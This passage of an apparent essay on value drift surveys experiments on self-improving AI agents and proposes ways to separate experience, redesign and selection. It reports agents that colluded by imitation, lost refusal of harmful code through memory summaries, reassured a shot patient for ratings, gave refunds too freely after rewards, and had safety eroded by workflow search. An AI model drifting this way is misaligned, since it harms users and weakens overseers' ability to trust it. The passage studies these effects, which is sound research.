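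Current self-improving systems give little reason to expect agents to take care to preserve their values by default. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposed 99 rewrites of itself over eight days. The system accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade on a set of research tasks from 0.703 to 0.778. The system would also have accepted a rewrite that changed the agent's values, provided that rewrite earned a higher grade.

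### Hanson on the values of descendants

Hanson thinks large changes in values are the historical norm. When foragers became farmers, they came to accept harder work, greater inequality and stricter rules, much of which their ancestors would have hated. People in rich countries today would shock most of those farmers. Nobody managed to stop these changes, and Hanson sees little reason to expect our descendants to share our values, even if nobody ever builds a copyable mind. On this view, people who fear that AI systems will have strange values are largely afraid of the future in general.

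If people in 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, they might have preserved slavery. Preventing all drift in values would also require something like the lasting global institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which has its own dangers.

But history may make drift in values look better than it is. We approve of most of the changes that produced us, as almost any generation would of those that produced it, because each judges the past by its own values. The minds in Bostrom's scenario that had given up music for work might also consider that change progress.

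Past changes in human values took place in people with much the same biology. Farmers and foragers both loved their children, made friends and disliked pain. If the technology allowed it, an operator could remove any of these traits from an emulation and sell copies the same day. We can therefore learn little from the history of human values about how far the values of copyable minds could change.

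Drift in values could harm ancestors, as well as disappoint them, if generations pass quickly enough. A medieval farmer never had to live with people from the twenty-first century, but an emulation might see hundreds of generations of its descendants within a few years, while it still needed hardware that they wanted.

Hanson has more recently worried about cultural drift among humans. He thinks that competition between many small, poor societies used to remove harmful changes in values, and that this check has weakened as societies have become richer and more alike. In Price's terms, transmission keeps changing values while selection does little to correct the harmful changes. This is consistent with his claim that change is normal, but it implies that normal change can go badly.

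### Agents that learn from rewards

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents that modify themselves. Most of these experiments track behaviour, such as whether an agent refuses harmful requests, which is only indirect evidence about its values.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. Over five rounds, they gave it easy problems and added its past choices and rewards to its prompt. They then tested it on hard problems. Using the tool lowered the reward by 0.5 units compared with reasoning without it. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2 units, so the tool had to raise the chance by about 42 points.

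The model learned to avoid the tool on easy problems and carried the habit over to hard ones. In the version trained with a method called GRPO, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% with no history to 17.2% after five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without this training, the model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%. This is drift through experience, since the weights stayed the same and deleting the history would have restored the original behaviour. The baseline had no history, so a comparison with an equally long history of hard problems would show more clearly what caused the fall.

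Han and colleagues also had eight agents play a game in which each could collude with the others. In one version, colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if at least four agents colluded and by 0.8 otherwise. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. Training against collusion initially reduced it, from 76.8% to 35.7% with GRPO. But every agent could see the results of earlier rounds, and in one game the number of trained agents colluding rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early failures usually reduced it.

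Collusion spread entirely because agents imitated what had worked, although the pattern looks like selection. The same eight agents took part in every round and none left more copies than another, so the selection term was zero. If they could have spent their capital on copies, selection would have added to the effect, because three successful rounds would have left each colluder with 73% more capital than an agent that stayed out.

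Training did hold up in another of the group's tests, in which eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds. Some agents' role was to raise the number, and the others' was to lower it. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely broke them, while violations increased among untrained agents.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects from memory. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

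Another experiment had a stronger control. It used 40 cases with histories that the researchers wrote by hand. In one, an agent had learned that reassuring patients earned good ratings, and it recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Several leading models acted against the interests of users or others in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the histories.

Drift through memory can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved safely until about round 60. Then, just after granting an unreasonable request and receiving a high rating, it began to give refunds too freely. An operator who tested such an agent only occasionally could easily miss the change.

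Drift was more gradual when learning changed the weights. Shao and colleagues studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the models became steadily less safe on a standard test. This could happen without harmful training data. Further safety training raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. This drift also came from experience, but every later copy of the weights would inherit it, and deleting a memory file would not undo it.

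### Agents that redesign themselves

In their experiment that comes closest to selection, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a system that searches for better ways to organise several calls to a language model. They ran it for 20 iterations and kept the workflow that scored best on coding problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and picked one, but it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous.

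Selection and redesign both contributed here, since AFlow produced the variants and the coding score determined which one survived. To separate their effects, researchers could run the same search but choose the surviving workflow at random. If refusals fell just as far, selection for coding ability would not be the cause.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied redesign more directly. Six language models each began with an empty set of standing instructions. They could rewrite, test and replace these instructions, and each time they left a message for the next version. Some runs asked the model to improve itself, some asked it to make itself happier, and some gave it no goal. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

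Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four common values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) after an earlier version had included it. On average, 99% of the instructions mentioned the user when the model's goal was to improve itself, compared with 31% when its goal was to become happier.

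These results concern what the instructions said, which can change without much effect on behaviour. In one run that reached 101 versions, GPT-4o kept describing its changes as major advances, but it was mostly replacing adjectives. Stroganov regenerated answers from before and after 20 of these changes and had a judge compare them without knowing which was which. The judge could not reliably tell any pair apart. Behaviour could also drift while the wording stayed the same, and these results would not show it.

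The stability of the core values is less surprising given that the same model, with unchanged weights, wrote every version in a run. Each run was therefore more like one author revising a text than a series of descendants. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final instructions were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers.

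Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, instead gave agents particular values and observed the effects. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions. Some had instructions favouring openness to change, and others had instructions favouring conservation (caution and continuity). Control groups received either no values or an irrelevant text of similar length. The researchers ran each set of instructions ten times on each of six tasks.

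Agents with openness values wrote longer and more complex programs. Across all tasks, their final scores were higher than those of agents without values in about 69% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Conservation values lowered scores, and the irrelevant text made no detectable difference. The experiment did not copy successful agents more often than others, so it did not show selection. However, an operator who kept the best-scoring agents would also favour openness, perhaps without knowing it, and selection could start this way.

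In those runs, the software restored the original values before every session. When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own values on one task, the differences in score between groups shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Agents that started with openness values did worse than before, and those that started with conservation values did better. The values drifted as the agents redesigned them. Most of the revised statements became specific to the task, and many grew to several times their original length. The shared model or the shared task could explain why the groups became more alike.

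### Why nobody has yet observed drift in whole minds

The experiments differ in what one round passes to the next.

| Experiment | What later rounds inherited | Length | Main cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, tool use | Record of choices and rewards | 5 rounds | Experience |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | Record of everyone's choices | 3 rounds | Experience (imitation) |
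| Shao and colleagues, memory | Summaries of past work | 3 rounds | Experience |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Weights | 200 steps | Experience |
| Shao and colleagues, workflow | Organisation of model calls | 20 iterations | Redesign and selection |
| Stroganov | Instructions | Up to 101 versions | Redesign |
| Liang and colleagues, revised values | Values, program and notes | 15 sessions | Redesign |

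Only the self-training experiment changed the weights, and it followed individual models instead of a population in which some left more copies than others. In the other experiments, an unchanged model read new text or ran inside new software. An experiment on whole minds would let weights, memories and instructions all change and pass to descendants, while many lineages competed for copies over many generations. Nobody can yet do this with emulations, and it would be very expensive with large AI models.

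Successive commercial models are the closest thing to such a lineage. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the values of several generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models. From GPT-2 to GPT-5, the GPT models moved towards a more compact and consistent set of values, and developers' alignment methods changed the direction of the shift. These models had different weights and replaced one another, but their developers changed the training data, size and methods between releases and decided which versions to build on. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of redesign from those of selection.

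### When drift is an improvement

Even if we measured how far values had drifted, we would not know whether the drift was bad. Nearly every change is a loss by the ancestor's values and an improvement by the descendant's. Somebody who believes in moral truths could say that drift is good when it brings a mind closer to them, but would still need a way to tell when this had happened.

Knowing why A's values changed may help in judging the change. If A stops correcting clients because it has learned that blunt criticism makes them ignore good advice, it has changed for a reason it might have accepted all along. If it stops because flattery brings in more work, the reward alone explains the change. An operator could test this by repeating A's year with the rewards reversed. A value that reverses whenever the rewards do probably didn't come from moral insight.

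The operator could also test a change in values by starting A's first saved state, showing it what its descendant has learned, and asking whether it approves. Humans can only guess what their ancestors would have said. The answer would not settle the matter, because the ancestor might be prejudiced, as a slaveholder's saved state might be against abolition, or might be persuaded by a clever but bad argument. Still, approval from an informed ancestor would be some evidence that the change was more than an accident of what happened to be rewarded.

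Selection can change which values are common without anyone changing their mind. If clients preferred kind minds, those minds could become more common, and that might be a good result. But it would give us no reason to think kindness was right, any more than the spread of flattery would justify flattery.

### What records would separate the causes

To separate the causes of drift, researchers would need to record each mind's parents and how many copies it left, and test its values when it starts, when the operator saves it, and after any redesign. Changes between the start and the save come from experience, and later changes come from redesign. Researchers could then use the number of copies each mind left to calculate the effect of selection.

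In the example with 100 minds, the operator might find from such records that experience accounted for 0.004 of the transmission loss and redesign for 0.006. The remaining 0.043 of the 0.053 fall would be due to selection. The operator could test whether candour itself reduced the number of copies by running otherwise identical minds with and without it, much as Liang and colleagues did with openness.

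Experiments could also switch off one cause at a time. Copying every mind equally often would remove selection, returning every instance to its starting state would remove experience, and banning edits would remove redesign. Testing all eight combinations of these causes, each on or off, would show whether they strengthen one another. For example, experience might turn a few minds into flatterers, which selection then makes more common.

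The tests would need care. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index that combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output. Changes in wording alone would have made GPT-4o's 101 versions look far more unstable than its answers were. Language models also judge their own progress poorly. Stroganov examined 631 notes that models wrote while trying to improve themselves and found none that considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

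Researchers could reduce both problems by running each test many times and by retesting the original saved state alongside its latest descendants. Any change in the original's score would come from the test or its surroundings, because the saved state had not changed. Researchers would also need many independent lineages, because a thousand instances that share the same weights can all drift for the same reason and might provide little more evidence than one.
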